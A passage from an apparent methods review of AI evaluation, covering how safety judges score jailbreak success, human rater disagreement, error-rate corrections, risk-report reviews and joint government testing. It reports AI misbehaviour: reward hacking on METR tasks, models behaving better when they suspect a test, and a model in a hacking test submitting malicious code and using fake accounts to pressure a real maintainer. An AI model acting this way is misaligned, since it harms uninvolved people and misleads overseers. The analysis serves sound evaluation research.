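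The evaluator then has to turn these verdicts into a score. Yes-or-no verdicts only need counting, but ratings need a cutoff and labels need a rule for grouping them. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, count partial compliance as a successful attack when they summarise agents' behaviour, but count only full compliance when they measure agreement between judges.

### Eight graders on the same responses

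*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated graders on identical outputs. Two older Llama models each received 520 harmful requests under the same attack, and the first author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. The graders were a search for 37 refusal phrases, three classifiers (systems built to sort text into categories), and GPT-4o with four judge prompts.

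| Grader | Attack success, Llama 2 (%) | Attack success, Llama 3 (%) | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6 | 4.6 | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
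| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The lowest and highest attack success rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, are for the same 520 responses from Llama 3. All eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that humans labeled as successes, so the score depended largely on the responses that were hard to grade. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale counted 48 successes, the same total as the human labels, but only 32 of them were responses that humans had also labeled as successes.

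Two of the graders ranked the models' vulnerability in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly those involving fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation was given only the response, without the request, and flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

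Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two classifiers flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. The human labelers had a written rule that for severe requests, such as those about weapons, any steps towards the goal counted as harmful, even if they would not work. Fake news counted only if it was plausible enough to cause harm.

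The attack success rate depended on the cutoff, even though the ratings stayed the same. On the 1–5 scale, the rate was 4.6% when a rating of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published work. On the 0–10 scale, it varied only between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most ratings were close to 0 or 10.

Published studies often leave these choices unexplained. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Their own comparison is limited because one person supplied all the human labels, so a kappa of 0.81 partly reflects how closely one judge prompt matched that person's rule.

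### Judges on adversarial outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result. The research team attacked four open models in five ways and compared the scores from four published safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The team labelled 2,370 responses itself and hired outside workers to label the rest. Labels ran from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or higher counted as harmful.

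The team then balanced the data so that half the responses for each model and attack were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges were right only slightly more often on average. Changing the cutoff could not fix this. For one judge and one model, the chance that a harmful response received a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

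The team attributes this to developers validating judges on outputs quite unlike those that attacks produce. An attack may distort the text, the tested model may write in an unfamiliar style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. These effects also combine unpredictably. On harmful requests with no attack added, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

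However, the near-chance accuracy applies to an unusually difficult sample. The team gave people only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. Such selection can greatly change how often a judge agrees with people. In data from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation agreed with 92% of the human labels overall, but with at most 35% on the 112 disputed responses.

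The sample is more informative about false alarms. Of the sampled responses that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five flags were wrong. Reported attack success rates count flagged responses as successes.

The team corrected the reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. At the sample's overall precision of 22%, a reported rate of 80% would become about 17%. Precision varied between attacks, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

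False alarms matter most when an evaluator collects many responses to each request and counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. The team recommends requiring several flagged responses before counting a success. The team's correction can only lower a score, because nobody checked the responses that StrongREJECT passed as safe, and some may have been harmful.

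### Languages and safety criteria

Part of the problem is that "safe" can mean different things. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six judges' yes-or-no answers on six criteria, including whether a response was safe, was a refusal or contained warnings. One set of questions had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. Another had 56 questions about violence and other obvious harms. The researchers also translated everything from English into five languages.

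| Agreement among six judges, English (Krippendorff's alpha) | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Was the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Was it a refusal? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Did it contain warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Was it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe 74% of the time, but chance would have produced about as much agreement because most of them rated nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. This is a disagreement about policy that a clearer rubric could settle.

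Individual judges were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one Hindi response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original, which lacked the same warning, safe. When the researchers reworded responses in ten ways, the judges' agreement with themselves on safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Some of the changed verdicts may have been right, since one rewording made the advice more confident and another more cautious. The study also had no human labels to show which verdicts were correct.

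### Judges from the same provider

A judge may also favour models from its own developer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations. A careful model should notice that information is missing and avoid a confident answer. Four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, responded to the conversations, and the same four then judged all the responses.

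When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated its own responses overconfident in 14% of conversations, the second-lowest rate among the four models. The other three judges put its rate at 30% on average. When each model's ratings of itself were excluded, GPT-5.5 dropped to third.

GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models, so only part of that 16-point gap could be favouritism. After Afrasyab adjusted for leniency, about 10 or 11 points remained. With only 50 conversations, that remainder was not statistically significant on its own. Across all four models, though, the effect was stronger when each model was matched with its own judge than in any of the 23 other possible matchings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no sign of favouring itself. The study included only one model per company, so its results cannot show whether a judge favours its developer's models, its own answers or a familiar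 style.

Using judges from other companies avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The judges approved 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 responses, and that clinician approved 52%.

### When judges agree with people

Other studies find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour, the judge's kappa with human raters was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between the raters. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges' agreement with a panel of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of agreement between the experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives a median of 0.78 across ten studies.

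Agreement between AI judges and human raters seems to depend most on what the judge has to decide. In *ASPI*, kappa between judge and human raters was 0.905 for whether an attack had succeeded, which the judge could check against a stated goal and a record of actions, but 0.540 for whether the agent had completed the user's task. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, kappa was 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral", which a judge can check by looking for a referral in the text, and 0.34 for "Embellishes", which requires the judge to interpret what counts as embellishment.

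A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on whether the outputs resemble those used for validation. The healthcare review cites a Claude judge whose kappa with human raters fell from 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts to 0.24 on altered ones. The low accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* fits this pattern, although the *ASPI* result shows that a judge can do well when an attack is involved. The *ASPI* judge had to identify concrete actions, while the safety judges had to decide whether distorted text was harmful.

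A judge's validation results also depend on the sample. A set full of plain refusals will overstate how well the judge performs in ordinary use, and one that contains only disputed responses will understate it.

A judge with moderate accuracy may still rank models correctly if it makes similar errors on all of them. In *LexRubric* (2026), a set of open-ended legal tasks, agreement with legal experts on individual rubric items was only 0.589 (kappa), but different judges ranked the models consistently. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance questions, the judge was mostly too generous. This inflates the models' scores but has little effect on their ranking if all of them benefit equally.

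### Validation and panels of judges

The most direct remedy for an AI judge's errors is to have people label a sample of outputs from the test itself. The judge's published accuracy is a poor substitute if it was measured on different models, languages or attacks. The sample should include responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because any successful attacks it missed will be among the ones it passed.

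Measuring a judge's error rates requires labeling more responses when successes are rare. A random sample of 200 responses from the study by Wan and colleagues would contain only about nine successes, too few to measure reliably how many the judge misses. An evaluator can label a larger share of the flagged and borderline responses, but then has to correct for that selection when calculating the error rates.

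Adding judges often helps less than evaluators might hope, because voting removes errors that judges make independently but not errors they share. In the psychosis study, the majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges approved 31 of the 50 responses that clinicians checked, but the stricter clinician approved only 74% of those 31. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

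*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rewriting the rubric to make AI judges agree, using five judges and three datasets. Rewriting the clauses that caused the most disagreement increased agreement among the judges more than rewriting other clauses did, but it did not bring their scores closer to those of human raters.

Using several judges still helps to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. If one judge rates Llama 2 as safer and another rates Llama 3 as safer, evaluators should report both results.

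### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple arithmetic can correct the overall score. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it for AI judges. It requires the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real successes that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of failures that it correctly rejects:

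corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an attack really succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and two evaluators grade the same responses with different judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Real successes flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 45 | 9 |
| Reported success rate | 13.5% | 6.9% |
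| Corrected success rate | 10% | 10% |

For Judge A, the calculation is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%. One evaluator reported almost twice the other's rate, and the correction removes the entire difference, but it does not identify which verdicts were wrong.

The direction of the error depends on how common successes are. Judge A overestimates the success rate whenever the true rate is below 33%, because false alarms then outnumber missed successes. A strict judge like B underestimates it unless successes are very rare.

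In practice, evaluators have to estimate both error rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity produces a rate of 30%. Narrowing the 95% interval for the corrected rate to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test responses.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new responses. If Judge A's specificity fell to 90% on a new attack, it would flag 180 responses. An evaluator who still used 95% in the formula would get a corrected rate of 15.3%, although the true rate was 10%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs written entirely by humans, and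 the paper calls the assumption plausible but untested for such pairs.

The assumption is especially risky when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 when graded against those answers, but raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the effect of that difference.

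Separate labels for each model reduce this risk but double the labelling cost. With these labels, another method that combines human labels and judge verdicts showed Gemma ahead, although it put the lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ widely.

If a judge with perfect specificity flags nothing, the formula gives a corrected failure rate of zero, whether the judge normally catches 90% of failures or only 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents handling customer transactions, argues that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If such labels showed that the judge catches 20% of failures, no flags in 1,000 conversations would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%.

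## Human raters and expert conclusions

Evaluators usually measure an AI judge's errors against human labels, but human raters can disagree about the same output. A rater may have misread it. The rubric may not cover the case, for example when a model gives bomb-making instructions that would not work. Or two raters may understand both the output and the rubric but disagree because they hold different values or know different things.

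An evaluator can often tell these causes apart. A rater who made a slip will usually correct it on seeing the output again. Disagreements caused by an unclear rubric tend to cluster on one kind of case and shrink once someone rewrites the rule. Disagreements caused by differences in values or expertise remain after raters see the output again and the rule is rewritten, and they tend to divide raters by background.

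### How far raters agree

Raters agree most when they only have to recognise something concrete. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people checked whether a model had refused harmful requests and whether its responses were unsafe. Two people also reviewed the prompts in *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models. One of their tasks was to confirm or reject a proposed category for each prompt, which probably raised agreement because both started from the same suggestion.

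Raters in other studies made finer judgements. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) covers requests that combine images and text, and its two raters chose between allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled the actions of agents that operate a phone, with a separate label for actions that simply failed. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people judged responses for harm to disabled people.

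| Study | Raters | Material | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Component Translation* | 2 | 185 responses | Refusal or not; unsafe or not | Kappa 0.95 and 0.96 |
| *SalamahBench* | 2 | Sample of Arabic prompts | Three separate decisions | Kappa 0.82 to 0.89 |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | 2 | 27,819 requests and answers | Allow, warn, review, refuse | 85.5% |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | 2 | 40 borderline actions | Safe, unsafe, failed | Kappa 0.75 |
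| *DisaBench* | 4 | 525 responses | Harmful or safe | Mean kappa 0.31 |

Kappa depends on how common each label is, but that cannot explain the whole range of kappa values, because raw agreement also varied. The raters for *Component Translation* gave the same verdict on safety in 99% of cases, compared with 73% for *DisaBench*.

In *Guarding with Judgment*, 518 of the 4,032 disputes were between "warn" and "review". In the rest, at least one rater wanted to allow or refuse the request. Merging those two middle labels would therefore have removed only about an eighth of the disagreement.

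The way an evaluator settles disputes can change the result. The *DisaBench* raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses, and a fifth person then labelled 57 of these harmful, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been 17.5% if the disputed responses had been left out, about 13% if they had all been counted as safe, and 40% if they had all been counted as harmful. Any of these rules is defensible, so a harm rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which one they used.

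*DisaBench* also has the clearest evidence of real differences between people. Each rater gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. Agreement was lowest on responses that expressed pity (kappa 0.09) and among the highest on physical harm. The raters' median harm scores for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Two evaluators with different raters might therefore agree about which harms are worst but publish different totals.

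Experts also disagree. In Afrasyab's study of medical conversations with missing information, two independent clinicians read the same 50 answers. One judged 52% of them suitably cautious and the other 70%, so they disagreed on at least nine answers.

The gap between the two clinicians did not shrink when flawed questions were removed, which suggests that they had different standards of caution, though 28 answers are too few to establish this. Afrasyab had cut the conversations automatically, and found on inspection that 14 of the 33 distinct prompts could still be answered and that seven were administrative or rewriting tasks. On the 28 answers where the task was clinical and important information was missing, one clinician approved 46% and the other 68%.

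*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which used a five-level harm scale, similarly attributes raters' disagreement over some models' responses to real ambiguity rather than rater error. But a vague rubric could produce the same pattern if some models gave more responses that the rubric did not cover.

### The number of raters and items

Evaluators commonly collect three to five ratings per item and keep only the most common one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough to make evaluations reproducible. The usual calculations treat every rating as independent, but the same person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them.

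Suppose the share of responses that a rater calls harmful varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five raters then has a standard error of 4.5 points, however many responses they read. Two evaluators with five raters each could report harm rates 12 points apart by chance alone. With 40 raters each, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points.

Pandita and colleagues studied this with real ratings. In their most useful dataset, DICES, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers simulated two models by repeatedly drawing random samples of conversations and raters from DICES. The first model's outputs matched the human ratings, apart from differences due to the random choice of raters. The second model's outputs were the same, except that the researchers changed a fixed share of them at random. A sound comparison should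 find the first model better, and the researchers asked how many ratings it needed to do so with statistical significance.

| Ratings needed on DICES | Different raters drawn for each item | Same raters across all items |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label, 30% changed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Most common label, 20% changed | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| Full spread of labels, 30% changed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
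| Full spread of labels, 20% changed | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The right-hand column is the realistic one for DICES. At the 30% level, comparing the most common label took 5,000 ratings (40 raters on each of 125 conversations), while comparing the full spread of labels took 1,000 (100 raters on each of ten). The first method needs more ratings because keeping only the most common label discards most of the information about how raters disagreed.

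A second dataset contained social media comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters for every comment in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare the most common labels from 500 to 2,500. The best design still used one rater per comment. The dataset's small number of raters per comment may explain this, since DICES behaved much the same way when Pandita and colleagues reduced it to five raters.

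For contested judgements, three to five raters are probably too few, and an evaluator with a fixed budget should often use more raters and fewer items. The exact numbers are less certain, because the simulated models differed at random while real models differ systematically, and because drawing 100 raters from a pool of 123 is not fully equivalent to recruiting new people. For labels as clear as refusal, adding items is likely to help more than adding raters.

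### Training, discussion and calibration

In a calibration round, raters label the same small sample separately, compare their answers and agree on how to apply the rubric. The three experts who labelled data for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) did this with 50 samples on a three-level scale, and discussed every ambiguous case until they agreed. They later reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 on samples whose initial votes had split three ways. That is good agreement on difficult material, but without an earlier score for comparison, it does not show how much the discussions helped.

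The evidence for training in general is better. A 2011 meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul found that the intensity of training and the number of categories significantly affect agreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) cites it to explain mistakes by four people who labelled conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers examined 91 cases in which most human raters and most of three AI models disagreed about a user's intent. They found two recurring kinds of human error. In one, raters relied on surface signs of harm. The researchers say better training would probably reduce that error, but safety rules change so often that retraining everyone each time would cost too much.

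The three AI models, given the same detailed rules, were unanimous more often than three human raters. The models are consistent, but they may all be misinterpreting the rules in the same way.

Discussion can also remove disagreement that should be kept. If a disabled rater sees contempt in a response that the others think is kind, reaching consensus may discard the most informed opinion. Agreement rises whether the group corrects a mistake or gets a minority to give in, and the studies described here do not separate these effects. A direct test would have raters label new material independently before and after a calibration round, then check whether differences linked to background or expertise had disappeared along with the mistakes.

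For now, evaluators can keep each rater's first label as well as the agreed one, so that a second evaluator can apply a different rule for resolving disagreements without hiring more raters. *Component Translation* keeps both labels in its archive.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Raters may agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether it succeeded. METR's standard rule is to count a confirmed reward hack as a failure, which cut its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. METR finds reward hacks by searching the runs with language models and keywords and by looking through them by hand. Several people then check each flagged run and decide its score.

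Another evaluator might have treated the reward hacks differently. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four legitimate successes, three reward hacks and three ordinary failures. Its success rate is 40% if the hacks count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% (four out of seven) if they are excluded. The evaluator could also close the loophole and repeat the three hacked runs, which would give a rate from 40% to 70%.

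METR's rule suits a claim that a model can complete the task as intended, because a hacked run is no evidence that the model could do the work. The rule may underestimate the model, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Repeating the runs would test this directly, but it costs more and the model may find another loophole.

It is also not always obvious whether a shortcut is a reward hack, because evaluators first have to decide what the task is supposed to represent. The coding agents in Cursor's study that looked up an existing fix avoided solving the problem the benchmark set, but a programmer who did the same at work would have done nothing wrong.

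The choice mattered even more for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the second figure mainly shows that the model exceeded the test's range. Both figures for GPT-5.4 were within that range, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

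### Anthropic and METR on misalignment risk

Conclusions about risk draw on many such results at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) as low. The rating had been "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that METR's best guess was also low.

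Anthropic and METR had different reasons for the verdict. Anthropic's argument combines limits on what its models can do in secret, evidence that the models are not badly misaligned, and safeguards that would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were. METR accepted the verdict mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

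One step in Anthropic's argument shows why METR might want more. The company says that severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence, from earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, its training process and tests of the models. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they would fail for unrelated reasons, but a much weaker one if a single problem could undermine several of them, for instance if models had recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason. Anthropic lists the possibility that models are more aware of being evaluated than it believes as a limitation of the report.

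The two parties mainly differ on the standard of proof. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no separate evidence to set against it, although that version included examples missing from the public one. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, under terms agreed before METR's newer arrangement, but METR says that the review had no redactions and that no conclusion changed.

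The difference in reasons will matter more as models improve, because evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe could not reassure people about a more capable successor. Evidence that the model is well aligned still could, if the successor were trained in a similar way.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It disagrees about Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, which it says the models had plausibly crossed.

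Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Without an accepted method, each reviewer has to decide how much evidence is enough, and two careful reviewers can easily disagree.

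### UK AISI and Anthropic on the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI hacking test. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis in October.

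Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 alone. The tenth run presumably used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to which UK AISI attributed two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so the two counts are consistent.

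The parties also largely agree on what went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed this and some earlier incidents to poor operational security, willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that an action it favours is acceptable. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) supports the motivated reasoning explanation with experiments.

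Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary of its work just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

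Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file.

Some conclusions differ only in wording. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", while Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI say their evidence "supports the hypothesis" of motivated reasoning. The first phrase describes what the model did to the maintainer and the second describes how the model justified it, so both can be right.

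XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. It never attacked in their replays of the incident, but it more often wrote that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

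This disagreement is about a fact nobody has established yet. More replays of the same kind would not settle it, because both explanations predict that the newer model will behave well. A simulation that Opus 5.5 did not recognise would be much more informative, and UK AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

Järviniemi and colleagues discount good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, but recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This difference makes sense because a model that attacks whenever it believes nobody real is involved will be dangerous whenever that belief is mistaken. Mythos 5, for example, had good reason to think it was in a test but was wrong about who its target was.

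The two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings during the investigation, so the agreement between their accounts is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for a separate review, which will be a better check.

### Epoch AI and Anthropic on Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

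Much of this difference is in the wording. "Hacking ability" covers both finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack, and Epoch confirmed a leap in only one of them. On finding flaws, the two differ over how much proof a claim needs. A long list of new flaws shows that a model can find them, but an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same budget and software. To measure the gain, an evaluator would have to run both models on the same programs with equal budgets, then count the confirmed flaws that only the newer one found.

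Anthropic's decision to restrict the model does not depend on the answer. Attackers can exploit flaws that someone else has found, including published ones that many users have not yet fixed, so a large jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws would by itself be a reason for caution.

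## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Evaluators who work separately often discover they disagree only after both have published, when neither has seen the other's code or logs. To look for such differences deliberately, the international network of government AI institutes ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Subject | Members that ran the models |
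|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | US, UK and Singapore |
| Second, February 2025 | Safeguards of two models in ten languages; hacking skills of one model | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking |
| Third, July 2025 | Safety of two agents in nine languages; hacking skills of two open models | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

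The institutes were more interested in testing methods than in the models. For the pilot, they mainly wanted to practise running a test together, so they accepted mathematics and reading tests that strong models had probably already mastered.

### The mathematics and reading scores in the pilot

The mathematics test was GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The three institutes already used similar set-ups. Each gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score, 89.9%, was still well below the other two.

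According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes of the difference in their scores. Their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score came within 0.2 points of the American one.

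In the reading test, SQuAD2.0, a model answers questions about short passages. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should say so instead of inventing one. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model's answer includes.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
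| US | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much they mattered, and the American team spent extra time tuning its instructions for this test. Among the choices they published, Singapore and the UK differed only in Singapore's use of four worked examples, which may explain the 4-point gap between their scores. The American prompt differed from the British one in two ways, so the pilot cannot show which of them helped.

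The mathematics gap was an error because all three institutes were trying to measure the same thing, but faulty software settings cut the model off mid-calculation. No one testing a model's arithmetic would choose to do that, so the teams had no disagreement left once they found the fault.

The reading gap would remain even if the code had no errors. The British score reflects what a user gets from a plain question, while the American score is closer to what the model can do when someone puts effort into the prompt. Averaging these with Singapore's score gives 77.8, which doesn't measure either of those things. The institutes therefore documented their prompts and reported the range of scores across them.

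The same setting can be an error or a deliberate choice. A low token limit is an error if it cuts off answers without the evaluator noticing, but a company that plans to cap the length of replies in its own product might set one on purpose. An outsider who sees only the two scores cannot tell which it was.

A smaller gap in the mathematics scores also remained after the debugging. The British result was still 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the standard error of the difference if the published margins are standard errors. Chance is a weaker explanation than that figure suggests, because both institutes used the same questions. The UK had used different worked examples, which may explain the gap, but the published account does not examine this possibility.

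### Variance between the three institutes

Statisticians divide the spread in such results into two parts:

total variance = within-evaluator variance + between-evaluator variance

The within-evaluator part of the variance reflects how much an institute's score changes when it repeats the same test. The between-evaluator part comes from lasting differences in the institutes' methods. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the institutes' scores gives an estimate of the between-evaluator part.

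Singapore AISI does not define the published margins, 0.5 points for the US and 0.6 for the UK, but they match the simple formula for a standard error. For the US score of 96.4% on 1,319 questions, the formula gives √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), or 0.5 points. The same calculation for the UK gives 0.6.

| GSM8K | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, US, UK and Singapore (%) | 96.4, 94.8, 89.9 | 96.4, 94.8, 96.2 |
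| Average (%) | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Total variance (squared points) | 11.5 | 0.76 |
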